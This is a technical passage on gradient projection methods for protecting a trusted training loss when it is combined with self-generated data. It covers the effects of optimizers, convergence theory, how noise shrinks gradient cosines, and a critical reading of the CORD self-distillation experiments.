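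Adaptive scaling alone can reverse the result. Let a = (1, 1) and b = (−3, 1). Their inner product is −2, and projection gives b′ = (−2, 2) and g = (−1, 3). The inner product of a and g is 2, which is positive, as the guarantee requires. Now suppose the second coordinate has had large gradients recently, so the optimizer multiplies it by 0.1. The step direction becomes (−1, 0.3). Its inner product with a is −0.7, so the trusted loss rises, because the optimizer has shrunk the only coordinate that was reducing it.

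Scaling can also make an update raise one loss when the unscaled update would have lowered both. *UP-MOPD* (2026), which concerns learning from several teacher models, gives the example of two gradients, (2, −1) and (0, 3). Their average, (1, 1), has a positive inner product with both, so a small unscaled gradient step lowers both losses. If an optimizer tripled the second coordinate, the step direction would be (1, 3), and its inner product with the first gradient would be −1, so a small step would raise the first loss.

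Part of the benefit remains under per-coordinate scaling. On a conflict, the projected update equals the plain sum plus a positive multiple of a. Scaling each coordinate of a by a positive number keeps its inner product with a positive, so under any given scaling the projected update still makes more first-order progress on the trusted loss than the plain sum does. In the example, scaling turns a = (1, 1) into (1, 0.1) and the plain sum (−2, 2) into (−2, 0.2). The inner product with a is then 1.1 for a alone, −0.7 for the projected update and −1.8 for the plain sum. Projection still beats the plain sum here, but it no longer matches training on trusted data alone.

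Momentum causes a different problem by bringing in gradients from earlier batches. With the common setting of 0.9, which Yu and colleagues use, each new gradient supplies only a tenth of the average. Suppose the stored average is (−1, 1), the current trusted gradient is (2, 0) and the projected update is (2, 2). The new average is 0.9 × (−1, 1) + 0.1 × (2, 2) = (−0.7, 1.1), which has an inner product of −1.4 with the trusted gradient. Ordinary training on trusted data has the same weakness, but there the stored average contains only trusted gradients. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) separates the two effects for a related method and notes that either can break the guarantee on its own.

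The remaining operations do less damage:

- Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero whatever the gradients are, so it opposes the trusted loss when that loss calls for larger parameters. In the *CORD* runs, the learning rate was 0.000001 and the decay setting 0.01, so each step shrank the parameters by only one part in 100 million.
- Clipping shortens the combined gradient if it exceeds a set length, which was 1 in the same runs. This cannot change the sign of ⟨a, g⟩, but it does break the match with trusted-only training, because b′ uses up part of the permitted length. Clipped to length 1, a = (2, 0) makes progress of 2, while g = (2, 2) makes about 1.4.
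- Yu and colleagues add a tiny constant, 10⁻¹², to the denominator of the projection formula to avoid dividing by zero. When ‖a‖² is itself that small, projection removes only part of the conflict.

One remedy for adaptive scaling is to include it in the projection. If D is the scaling of each coordinate, the formula becomes b′ = b − (⟨a, Db⟩/⟨a, Da⟩)a, applied when ⟨a, Db⟩ is negative. With a = (1, 1) and b = (−3, 1), the scaled step is about (0.64, 0.46), and its inner product with a is 1.1, the same as for a scaled step using a alone. However, AdamW's scaling depends partly on the current combined gradient, so a program would have to approximate it with the previous step's scaling, and this remedy would not correct for momentum.

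The alternative is to project the update after the optimizer has produced it. *UP-MOPD* notes that under plain gradient descent this is equivalent to projecting the gradient, but under AdamW it may not be. In the example, removing the opposing part of (−1, 0.3) leaves (−0.65, 0.65). The trusted loss is then unchanged to first order, which is weaker than the original guarantee.

### How much leaks through in practice

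Theory for these methods often does not cover the optimizer. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026), for example, proves its theorems for plain gradient steps but uses AdamW in its experiments, and acknowledges that its analysis does not cover AdamW. How often an optimizer reverses the result must therefore be measured.

*Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) reports such a measurement for a method that ranks its objectives and guarantees progress on a secondary one. Under Adam, a close relative of AdamW, the actual parameter change kept the guaranteed sign on 92.3% to 99.8% of steps. Under plain gradient descent with momentum, the sign was close to random. Yet both optimizers reached the same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity (having many parameters at zero). At least in that setting, the method did not need its guarantee to hold at each step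 to produce its final result.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurement for a fine-tuned language model in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. They study models that pick up an unwanted trait from narrow training data, such as a model that learns to give bad medical advice and then gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest single component of the change in each weight matrix. It then discards that model and fine-tunes again from the start, removing this component from every gradient before passing it to AdamW.

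If AdamW preserved the projection perfectly, the second model's weight changes should contain almost none of the removed component. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured how closely the total change lined up with that component, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each of 196 weight matrices in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean alignment | 0.718 | 0.015 |
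| Median alignment | 0.713 | 0.008 |
| Highest alignment | 0.976 | 0.061 |

The leak was small over one pass through 7,049 training conversations. The mean fell by a factor of about 49 and the median by about 93, and the worst matrix stayed below 0.07.

This is encouraging, but GRASP solves an easier problem than protecting a trusted loss, because the direction it removes stays fixed throughout training. An average of gradients at right angles to a fixed direction is also at right angles to it, so momentum cannot reintroduce that direction. A trusted gradient changes from batch to batch, so a gradient that was harmless to the last batch can oppose the next one. The GRASP result is therefore evidence about adaptive scaling more than about momentum, and it includes no trusted loss whose progress could be checked.

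### What PCGrad's convergence theorem covers

The results so far concern single steps. For PCGrad, which alters both gradients, Yu and colleagues (2020) also prove a theorem about where training ends up. It makes these assumptions:

- There are two losses, both differentiable and convex, which means bowl-shaped, with no local minimum worse than the best one.
- The gradient of their sum changes by at most L times the distance moved.
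- Training uses plain gradient steps with a learning rate of at most 1/L.

Under these conditions, PCGrad converges either to the lowest value of the summed loss or to a point where the two gradients have a cosine of exactly −1. The proof shows that each step taken in a conflict lowers the summed loss by at least

(η/2)(1 − cos²φ)‖a + b‖²

where φ is the angle between the gradients. This amount is zero only if the sum of the gradients is zero, which for convex losses is the minimum of the sum, or if the gradients are exactly opposed.

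Language-model losses are not convex. For non-convex losses, Yu and colleagues show that PCGrad either reaches a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed or finds one where the gradient of the summed loss is nearly zero. The bound on how long this takes gets looser as the gradients approach opposition. If the cosine can be as low as −0.99, the bound is about 50 times looser than for gradients at right angles. They also cover one form of momentum, but only for strongly convex losses and with settings that change at every step with the angle between the gradients. None of these results covers AdamW's adaptive scaling.

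Both outcomes of the theorem can be far from the trusted optimum. In the earlier model with one parameter w, the trusted loss is (w − 3)²/2 and the self-generated loss is (w − 1)²/2. With only one parameter, conflicting gradients always point in exactly opposite directions, so PCGrad stops as soon as w lies between 1 and 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, it stops at about 1.18 when started from w = 0 and at about 2.98 when started from w = 5. Ordinary training on the sum would reach 2 from either start. One-sided projection that protects the trusted gradient would remove the opposing gradient entirely and continue to 3.

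Every value from 1 to 3 in this example is a Pareto-stationary point, from which no small step lowers both losses to first order. Liu and colleagues define such a point as one where some weighted average of the gradients, with non-negative weights, is zero. With two losses, this means the gradients point in opposite directions or at least one of them is zero. Pareto-stationary points include the minimum of the trusted loss, the minimum of the self-generated loss and all the compromises between them. Liu and colleagues criticize PCGrad because it can converge to any of these points, with no control over which one.

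With many parameters and noisy batches, the two gradients are unlikely to point in exactly opposite directions, so PCGrad will usually continue towards a minimum of the summed loss. That minimum is a compromise between the two sources, and it coincides with the trusted optimum only if the self-generated loss is also stationary there.

One-sided projection avoids the compromise in the one-parameter example, but this result does not extend to larger models. With more parameters, b can have a component at right angles to a, which projection does not remove. At the trusted optimum, a is zero, so the formula leaves b unchanged and the next step moves the model away from the optimum unless b is also zero.

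A convergence result for the trusted loss needs a limit on the influence of b, and the theorem for CAGrad provides one. CAGrad keeps its update within c‖g₀‖ of a reference gradient g₀. For c below 1 and a small enough learning rate, Liu and colleagues prove that the sum of ‖g₀‖² over all steps is at most

2(starting loss − lowest possible loss) / (η(1 − c²))

Because the total is finite however long training lasts, the reference gradient must approach zero. The theorem uses the average gradient as the reference g₀, but the argument needs only the limit on distance, so it would also work with the trusted gradient as the reference. It would even cover one-sided projection on conflicts if the length of b′ were capped at c‖a‖ and either the always gate or the same cap applied when the gradients agreed. The model would then approach a stationary point of the trusted loss, but the learned signal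 would fade out as ‖a‖ shrinks. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, whereas the gradient of a small batch can remain large even at the optimum.

### One batch, one step, one surrogate loss

The protected gradient comes from a single batch, so it is only a noisy estimate of the gradient over all trusted data. Suppose the squared length of the noise is nine times that of the true gradient. The squared cosine between the batch gradient and the true one is then typically about 0.1. If b exactly opposes the true trusted gradient, projecting against the batch gradient fully protects the batch to first order but removes only about a tenth of the first-order harm to the full trusted set.

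A moving-average reference, like the one Hsieh and colleagues use, reduces this problem. Under ideal conditions, the 99% moving average described earlier would remove about 96% of the opposition, up from 10%. In real training the true gradient also changes, so the gain would be smaller.

The guarantee also covers only one step. Each step changes the parameters, the trusted gradient and, in reinforcement learning, the model's answers. A series of steps can still make the model worse on the trusted data, even if no step increased the loss on the trusted batch it used.

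In reinforcement learning, the loss is a surrogate for the average reward, which is what the developer wants to raise. Yu and colleagues hold the sampled answers, their scores and the self-teacher's probabilities fixed when they state the guarantee for *CORD*. The loss falls when the model makes well-scored answers in the batch more likely and poorly scored ones less likely. This can happen because the model moves probability from the wrong answers it sampled to wrong answers it did not sample, which need not improve the average reward. Yu and colleagues state that their result implies neither steady improvement in reward nor convergence.

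Besides the reward, their protected loss includes a penalty for moving away from the initial model and, when enabled, a term that encourages varied outputs. Projection preserves progress on this combined loss. If the penalty dominates the gradient on some batch, projection protects the model's closeness to the initial model more than its success at the task.

### Checking the actual parameter change

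A developer can test directly whether a step helped the trusted loss, with the optimizer's effects included. Yu and colleagues express first-order progress in terms of Δ, the actual change in the parameters, as p = −⟨a, Δ⟩. Using a fresh trusted batch for the gradient makes this a practical check:

1. Save a copy of the trained parameters before the step.
2. Let the optimizer take the step as usual, then subtract the copy from the new parameters to get Δ.
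3. Draw a trusted batch that played no part in the step and compute its gradient, ã, at the old parameters.
4. Compute p = −⟨ã, Δ⟩.

To first order, the step lowered the loss on the fresh batch if p is positive and raised it if p is negative. For the scaled step (−1, 0.3), a fresh gradient of (1, 1) would give p = −0.7η, revealing the failure that the inner product computed before the optimizer was applied did not show.

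The batch has to be fresh because the step fits the noise in its own batch. If the noise has nine times the squared length of the true gradient, ‖a‖² is on average ten times the true squared length. A plain step on a would then appear to make ten times as much progress on its own batch as it makes on the trusted data in general. The gradient of a fresh, independent batch is also noisy, so a single negative value of p means little. But this noise is independent of the step, so the average of p over many checks gives a fair estimate.

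Comparing p with the actual change in the fresh batch's loss over the step also helps. If p is positive but the loss rises, this suggests that the step is too long for the curvature. On the curved loss used earlier, with η = 0.15, p is 0.6 but the loss rises by 0.3. If p is negative on average, the problem is the step's direction, and running the optimizer from the same saved state on a alone would show whether the candidate gradient is responsible.

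Each check requires one more backward pass and a temporary copy of the trained parameters. With verifiable rewards, the old model must also generate new answers and the checker must score them. This is the slowest part of training, so checking every few dozen steps is more realistic than checking every step. Because p still concerns the surrogate loss, developers also need to measure the model's success rate on held-out problems with checked answers.

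## Does a conflict show that the self-generated data is wrong?

A conflict shows only that, to first order, a small step to reduce the loss on one batch would raise the loss on another. Wrong self-generated data can cause this, but so can sampling noise, a difference in wording or a real trade-off between two correct sources. False data can also produce gradients that align with those of a trusted batch or are unrelated to them. The sign of the cosine between the two gradients is therefore weak evidence about whether the data is true, especially if no one has measured how much the cosine varies by chance.

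### How often gradients conflict

In the shopping-task log from *CORD*, the reward gradient and the self-distillation gradient had a negative cosine in 1,322 of 2,741 mini-batches, or 48.2%. Yu and colleagues recorded the log with projection switched off, on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Two unrelated random directions have a negative cosine half the time, so chance alone predicts about 1,370 conflicts. If the records were independent, the standard deviation of that count would be about 26, so the observed count would be 1.85 standard deviations below the expected one. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. Successive mini-batches come from nearly the same model, so the records are probably not independent, which makes the gap even weaker evidence of a difference from chance.

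An even split could mean that the gradients are unrelated, but it would also arise if the two signals truly opposed each other on half the mini-batches and agreed on the rest. The size of the cosines could help distinguish these cases. If gradient noise were spread evenly over all 1.7 billion parameters, chance cosines would have a standard deviation of about 0.00002, and a cosine of −0.01 would clearly indicate a real conflict. Real gradient noise is concentrated in far fewer directions, so the chance spread is larger and has to be measured.

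The quantiles that Yu and colleagues plot cover only the conflicting records, so they don't show whether the negative cosines were larger in magnitude than the positive ones, or how large a cosine two batches from the same source would have had. A conflict-only gate would apply projection on about half the logged steps, but the log doesn't show whether those steps contained a disagreement worth removing.

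Conflicts can also follow a pattern when the overall split is nearly even. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) reports a mean cosine between the self-distillation and reward gradients of +0.14 on incorrect answers and −0.11 on correct ones. On average, self-distillation lowered the probability of the model's answers, whether or not they were correct. The reward gradient also lowers the probability of incorrect answers but raises that of correct ones, so the two gradients conflicted on the correct self-generated answers.

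One likely reason is that a model tends to sample tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than its teacher does. Averaged over the model's own samples, the teacher's log probability minus the model's is never positive. A stream of batches with a mix of right and wrong answers could then show conflict about half the time, even without noise.

### How noise shrinks a cosine

Let r be the share of a batch gradient's squared length that comes from the true gradient, which is the average over all the data from a source. The rest is noise. If two batches are independent, their noise adds nothing to the inner product on average, but it makes both gradients longer. The cosine divides by both lengths, so

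measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

With r₁ = 0.04 and r₂ = 0.09, the square root of their product is 0.06. A true cosine of 0.5 then appears as 0.03, and one of −0.5 appears as −0.03.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, derive a version for comparing the gradient from one noisy batch with the exact gradient. The expected cosine is about c/√(1 + ν/B), where c is the cosine without noise, B is the number of sampled answers or episodes, and ν is the noise scale. The noise scale is the variance of a single sample's gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Here r = 1/(1 + ν/B), so an r of 0.04 means the noise scale is 24 times the batch size. Raising r to 0.5 would require a batch 24 times as large.

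Longer tasks may make the noise worse. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues prove an upper bound on the noise scale that grows in proportion to the number of actions, as long as the true gradient does not shrink. They also measured higher noise scales at longer horizons, but in simulated control tasks, not in language models.

Measurements on language models suggest that the noise varies greatly with the type of training:

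- For supervised training on images and text, *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.847 between a gradient from 200 examples and one from 1,000 examples of the same dataset. If the 200 were among the 1,000, pure noise would already give 0.45. Allowing for that overlap, two separate sets of 200 would have a cosine of about 0.65.
- For reinforcement learning on maths problems, *GradAlign* (2026) estimates the cosines between policy gradients twice, with different random seeds. The two sets of estimates correlate at only 0.30 with 32 answers per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. The *CORD* runs used eight attempts per task, although each mini-batch pooled several tasks.

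Rounding also adds noise to gradients. In a case study of Gemma-4, *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) compares gradients for the same ten prompts in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. In the lowest block, the cosine between the 16-bit and 32-bit gradients was 0.29 for text prompts and 0.08 for image prompts. A developer who sees a small negative cosine in 16-bit training can check whether rounding is responsible by recomputing a few gradients at higher precision.

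The square-root formula also assumes that the noise in the two batches is independent. GRPO and self-distillation usually score the same answers, so their noise is correlated, which can raise or lower the measured cosine.

### Why a cosine of −0.03 can still matter

At a cosine of −0.03, projection removes 0.03² of the candidate gradient's squared length, or 0.09%. The candidate hardly changes, but the conflict may still be costly for the trusted loss. The share of protected progress that a plain sum loses is

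|cosine| × ‖b‖/‖a‖

If b is ten times as long as a, a cosine of −0.03 reduces the protected progress by 30%. If b is 1% as long as a, as in some of the *CORD* runs, the same cosine reduces it by 0.03%, and even exactly opposite gradients would reduce it by only 1%. It is therefore hard to judge harm from cosines without the gradient lengths.

The 30% refers to the loss on the trusted batch. The damage to the trusted data as a whole can be much greater. With the same r values, 0.04 and 0.09, and batch gradients of length 1 and 10, the true gradients have lengths of 0.2 and 3 and a cosine of −0.5, so their inner product is −0.3. A step on the trusted batch alone makes progress of only 0.2² = 0.04 on the trusted data as a whole, so the self-generated gradient does 7.5 times as much harm as the trusted gradient does good. Projecting against the noisy batch gradient removes only a share r₁ of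 this harm, or 4%, so a larger trusted batch or an averaged reference matters more than the choice of gate.

Data that is clearly related to a task can still produce gradients that have a small cosine with the task's gradient. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted examples of a rare task into ordinary training text. On the steps with those examples, the batch gradient had a mean cosine with the task's reference gradient of 0.08 in a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 in a 300-million-parameter model. Most of each batch was unrelated to the task, which diluted the task's contribution.

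### Correct data that conflicts with a trusted batch

Suppose every trusted example answers an arithmetic question with just a number. The trusted answer to "What is 17 × 6?" is "102", while the model's own answer begins "17 × 6 = 60 + 42" and also ends in 102. If the model gives each opening token a probability of 50%, the gradients for the scores of those tokens are (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which have a cosine of −1. At that token, projection would remove everything the self-generated answer contributes, although the answer is correct and its working might be useful. The trusted batch is too narrow to show that both openings are acceptable.

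Wording alone can cause much of this disagreement. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) compares gradients from different prompt templates and finds a mean cosine of about 0.54. Even so, the gradients pointed in opposite directions on 57% of the trainable parameters in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 64% in an 8-billion-parameter one. In the larger model, this share fell by about 23 percentage points from the first block to the last, which is consistent with the conflict starting in the surface form of the prompt. A test on the whole model would usually find agreement here, even though tests on small pieces of it would find many conflicts.

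Trusted sources can also conflict with each other. *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (Xiong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports recurring conflicts between the gradients for different visual skills, even though every training set had ground-truth answers. Conflict can even occur within one mini-batch from a single dataset. *GRAIN* (2026) divides such mini-batches into groups and finds that the cosines between the groups' gradients are frequently negative in failed training runs and higher in successful ones. Conflict was a sign of trouble in those runs, but a second data source could not have caused it.

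The stage of training matters too, because at the minimum of a weighted sum of two losses, any non-zero gradients point in exactly opposite directions, whatever the quality of the data. *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports negative cosines near convergence in all eight combinations of dataset and baseline that it measured. The strength of the conflict did not predict how much the paper's method helped (the correlation was −0.05). One dataset gained 0.36 points at a cosine of −0.72, while another gained 0.08 at −0.78. If conflict grows late in a run, training may simply be nearing the minimum of the combined loss.

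### False data that does not conflict

The gradient from a false answer can agree with the gradient from a trusted one because most of the text is the same. Suppose the trusted answer is "The answer is 102" and the self-generated answer is "The answer is 112". Suppose also that each answer has four tokens, and that each token's gradient has length 1 and is at right angles to the gradients at other positions. The three shared tokens each add 1 to the inner product, and the numbers subtract 1 if the model gives each of them a probability of 50%. The cosine is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so a conflict-only gate keeps the wrong answer in full. Once the model has learned the phrase "The answer is", the shared tokens contribute almost nothing and the same wrong answer causes a conflict.

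*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) explains such agreement more generally. Its theory assumes that each example's gradient combines a direction common to all tasks with a part specific to that example. Supervised fine-tuning averages the gradients, which preserves the common direction, so even unrelated tasks look aligned. Reinforcement learning that subtracts the group's average reward largely cancels this direction. If the assumption holds, a positive cosine between the two sources' gradients in supervised fine-tuning may show only that both sources contain fluent text in the expected format.

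Other errors don't affect the loss on the trusted batch, so a comparison with that batch can't reveal them. If all the trusted examples are arithmetic and a self-generated example says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the two gradients will be close to orthogonal. Under either gate, projection leaves the self-generated gradient almost unchanged, and the model still trains on the false statement.

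Gradients can still help find certain kinds of bad data. In *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced 20% of the responses in a training set with responses to other prompts. Their method, LOOM, compares each example's gradient with those of the other examples in the batch and keeps half of the batch. Only 3.6% of the examples it kept were corrupted. In a batch of 128, that means LOOM rejected about 23 of the 26 corrupted examples and about 41 correct ones. Any rule that keeps half of such a batch must reject at least 38 correct examples, so rejection doesn't show that an example is wrong.

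These errors were also unusually easy to detect, because a response to the wrong prompt has little in common with the rest of the batch. Errors from a mistaken majority vote can push the model in the same direction, as Wilson and colleagues argued, and so reinforce one another. If they filled most of a batch, the correct examples would stand out instead. Chen, Luo and colleagues warn that their method could give too little weight to rare but legitimate content, such as minority dialects.

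### How to test whether a conflict is real

The most direct test compares the conflict between sources with the disagreement within each source:

1. Hold the model's parameters fixed. Draw two trusted batches with no examples in common, and two such self-generated batches.
2. Compute the cosine between the two trusted gradients, the cosine between the two self-generated gradients, and the cosines between trusted and self-generated gradients.
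3. Repeat this many times and average each kind of cosine.
4. Divide the average cosine between sources by the square root of the product of the two averages within sources.

The average cosine within a source estimates its r, so the last step corrects for how much noise shrinks the cosine between sources. If the averages are 0.04 and 0.09 within the sources and −0.03 between them, the corrected cosine is −0.03/√(0.04 × 0.09) = −0.5. If an average within a source is close to zero, the correction is unreliable and the test needs larger batches.

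The batches must not share examples, because when an example is compared with itself, its noise always counts as agreement. In the experiment by Chen, Luo and colleagues, a similar selection method that compared each example with a group containing it chose corrupted examples 27.5% of the time, more often than random selection would.

Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, made this kind of comparison on Janus-Pro, a model that both answers questions about images and generates images. They trained it on pairs of better and worse outputs, and computed each gradient from a single pair. The 7-billion-parameter model gave these results:

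| Gradients compared | Mean cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and understanding | +0.040 | 0.061 |
| Generation and generation | +0.006 | 0.033 |
| Understanding and generation | −0.0001 | 0.0029 |

Between the two tasks, 47.5% of the cosines were negative, close to the share in the *CORD* log. Dividing −0.0001 by √(0.040 × 0.006) gives a corrected cosine of about −0.006, so noise was not hiding a strong conflict. A negative cosine can also easily be a false alarm. If the cosines within each task followed a bell curve, about a quarter of those for understanding and over 40% of those for generation would be negative.

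The 1-billion-parameter version had a mean cosine of only −0.003 between tasks, but 79.8% of the 200 cosines were negative, far more than expected by chance. Its generation gradients were about 11 times as long as its understanding gradients, so a cosine of −0.003 would reduce first-order progress on understanding by about 3%. Anyone applying a rule based on the size of the cosine would have dismissed this small but consistent conflict.

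Adhinarta and colleagues use a different control for self-distillation. They measure how well its gradient aligns with the GRPO gradient on held-out problems, then do the same for the GRPO gradient on the training problems. On Qwen3 models, the self-distillation gradient was consistently less aligned with the held-out gradient than the training GRPO gradient was, and it often pointed away from the held-out gradient. Extra noise could weaken the alignment but could not make it consistently negative.

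The training results fit this finding. After 200 training steps, Qwen3-8B scored 3.7 points higher on unseen programming problems with GRPO and 2.5 points lower with self-distillation. The self-teacher produced harmful token targets even though its context included an answer that had passed the tests.

A test of whether wrong labels cause a conflict should compute both gradients on the same inputs. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) shows why, using models that predict the properties of molecules. When the tasks shared all their molecules, gradient similarity had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured relationship between tasks. When they shared fewer than 30%, the correlation was no longer statistically significant, because differences between the molecules obscured differences between the tasks.

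A developer can check a sample of a language model's self-generated answers, correct their labels or rewards, and recompute the gradient on the same text. If the conflict with the trusted batch remains, wrong labels did not cause it.

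## Does projection help when verified rewards are mixed with self-distillation?

When the reward gradient is protected, projection has raised success more often than it has lowered it, but most of the published gains are small enough to have arisen by chance between two training runs. Nearly all the evidence comes from *CORD*, in which Yu and colleagues trained agents with and without projection.

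### The CORD experiments

The agents worked in two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, an agent has 50 actions to complete a text-based household task, such as putting a hot egg in the fridge. In WebShop, it has 15 actions to find and buy a product that fits a description. In both, the agent received a reward of 10 during training for completing the whole task and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for invalid actions.

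The main model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It trained for 150 iterations, each with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. The written advice in the self-teacher's context was specific to the task. For clothes, the advice was to select the required size and colour and then check the price.

Yu and colleagues tested three recipes, which all add a distillation loss to GRPO but use the self-teacher differently:

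- **Skill-SD** (λ = 0.001) raises the probability of a token if the self-teacher gives it a higher probability than the model does, and lowers it if the self-teacher gives it a lower one. Its loss, called k3, is e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ for each token, apart from an importance weight. Here ℓ is the logarithm of the model's probability minus the logarithm of the self-teacher's.
- **SDAR** (λ = 0.01), from *Self-Distilled Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), only raises probabilities. It gives each token a weight of 0.5 if the two probabilities are equal, almost 1 if the self-teacher's is much higher and almost 0 if it is much lower.
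- **GRPO+OPSD** (λ = 0.005) raises the probability of every token the model wrote, with equal weight.

They trained each recipe once with a plain sum of the gradients and once with projection when the gradients conflicted, protecting the reward gradient. They then tested each final model four times on a fixed set of tasks, with 128 episodes for ALFWorld and 500 for WebShop. The table gives success rates in percent.

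| Recipe | ALFWorld, plain sum | ALFWorld, projection | Change | WebShop, plain sum | WebShop, projection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-SD | 76.4 | 77.9 | +1.5 | 55.8 | 59.4 | +3.6 |
| GRPO+OPSD | 65.0 | 80.9 | +15.9 | 64.8 | 64.5 | −0.3 |
| SDAR | 73.8 | 77.7 | +3.9 | 60.7 | 64.6 | +3.9 |

GRPO alone reached 71.3% on ALFWorld and 59.2% on WebShop, so adding self-distillation with a plain sum made the agent worse in two of the six cases. With projection, every recipe did at least as well as GRPO alone.

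The ALFWorld averages combine large gains on some tasks with large losses on others. With Skill-SD, projection raised success by 18 points on tasks that involve cooling an object but lowered it by 11.5 points on tasks that involve examining one under a lamp. On WebShop, projection hardly changed GRPO+OPSD's success rate but lowered its graded score, which gives partial credit for a purchase, from 80.5 to 77.5.

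Yu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two of the recipes. On ALFWorld, projection raised success from 69.5% to 77.0% for Skill-SD and from 68.9% to 76.8% for SDAR. On WebShop, it raised SDAR from 65.8% to 68.7% but lowered Skill-SD from 71.6% to 69.8%.

Projection did better in all five ALFWorld comparisons. If it had no effect, this would happen about 3% of the time, so this result is the best evidence in its favour. On WebShop it did better in three comparisons and worse in two, with an average gain of 1.7 points.

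### The largest gain involved no teacher

The 15.9-point gain doesn't show whether projection can reconcile a reward with a self-teacher's signal, because the self-teacher has no influence on the GRPO+OPSD gradient. The loss for each token is the logarithm of the self-teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the model's. Training treats the self-teacher's probability as a constant, so it drops out of the gradient. Minimizing the remaining term makes every token the model wrote more likely, whether the answer was right or wrong. Yu and colleagues left this recipe out of the 7-billion-parameter comparison for that reason.

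Such a signal is close to pure noise. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Making the first more likely pushes their scores by (0.3, −0.3), and making the second more likely pushes them by (−0.7, 0.7). Since the model writes the first token 70% of the time, the average push is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. (The average is only approximately zero in real training, where the model changes a little between writing the answers and learning from them.)

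Noise with a small weight should barely affect the result, but the plain sum reached only 65.0% on ALFWorld, 6.3 points below GRPO alone. An unlucky training run could explain both this low baseline and the large gain over it.

The same explanation could also apply to the other comparisons. In five of the ten comparisons across both model sizes, the plain sum did worse than GRPO alone. Projection gained an average of 7.6 points in those five and 1.4 in the rest. A method that repairs damage from conflict would produce this pattern, but so would chance, because an unlucky plain-sum run falls below GRPO and is also easier for the next run to beat.

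### Which gradient to protect, and when

On WebShop, Yu and colleagues compared different choices of protected gradient and gate, using the 3-billion-parameter model and the k3 loss at two mixing weights. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Protected gradient | Gate | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | – | 55.75 | 56.75 |
| Reward | On conflict | 59.35 | 61.85 |
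| Reward | Always | 62.65 | 61.25 |
| Distillation | On conflict | 58.35 | 61.90 |
| Distillation | Always | 38.90 | 62.10 |
| Neither (PCGrad) | On conflict | 63.10 | 58.85 |

Nine of the ten projected runs beat the plain sum at the same weight. This is weaker evidence than nine independent wins would be, because all five comparisons at each weight use the same plain-sum run. If that run scored low by chance, every method would appear to help at that weight.

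When the method projected conflicting gradients, the choice of which gradient to protect made almost no difference. Protecting the reward gradient scored 1 point higher at the smaller weight and 0.05 points lower at the larger one. These runs give no evidence that the verified signal needs more protection than the unverified one.

The one bad result came from always projecting the reward gradient against the distillation gradient at λ = 0.001. This combination is risky because it projects even when the gradients agree. Suppose the reward gradient is (2, 0) and the distillation gradient, before weighting, is (1, 2). These agree, and their weighted sum without projection is (2.001, 0.002). Always projecting removes the reward gradient's component along the distillation gradient and adds back only a thousandth of the distillation gradient, which gives (1.601, −0.798).

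Progress on the reward loss falls from about 4 to 3.2, and progress on the distillation loss falls from about 2 to 0.005. The distillation loss falls behind despite being the protected one because the reward gradient had produced nearly all the progress on both. If the always gate protects the reward instead, the update is (2, 0.002), and the model loses very little progress.

This geometry does not explain why the same rule reached 62.10% at λ = 0.005. In the example, the larger weight changes the update only slightly, to (1.605, −0.79). Either small differences built up over training or one of the two runs was unusual.

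PCGrad's results are also hard to explain by geometry. It had the best mean at λ = 0.001 but fell below every one-sided variant at λ = 0.005. When the gradients conflict, PCGrad corrects the reward gradient exactly as the rule that protects distillation does. The only difference is that PCGrad also trims the distillation gradient, which is already tiny. For example, with a reward gradient of (2, 0), a distillation gradient of (−1, 2) and λ = 0.001, PCGrad's update is (1.6, 0.802) and the other rule's is (1.599, 0.802).

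Yet PCGrad's success rate was 4.75 points higher than the other rule's at the smaller weight and 3.05 points lower at the larger one. Because the two rules are nearly identical, differences this large and in opposite directions suggest that results vary a lot between training runs.

### How much two runs of the same method can differ

*CORD* reports one setting twice, which gives a more direct sign of this variation. With the k3 loss, λ = 0.005 and the reward protected on conflict, WebShop success is 61.85% in the comparison of projection rules and 55.55% in a comparison of distillation losses, each from a separate set of trained models. The 6.3-point gap is larger than five of the six changes in the main results, and the lower figure would put projection below the plain sum's 56.75%.

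The apparent effect of λ also depends on which set of models one uses. Yu and colleagues conclude from the second set that developers must tune λ separately for each distillation loss, partly because success with k3 fell from 59.35% to 55.55% as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.005. In the first set, the same increase raised success from 59.35% to 61.85%.

The deviations in the paper do not capture this variation, because they measure how much the score changes when one trained model attempts the same tasks again. They are 1.59 and 0.79 points for the two conflicting figures. Each final result in *CORD* comes from a single training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. One preliminary comparison used two seeds, but it protected the distillation gradient and measured success on training attempts.

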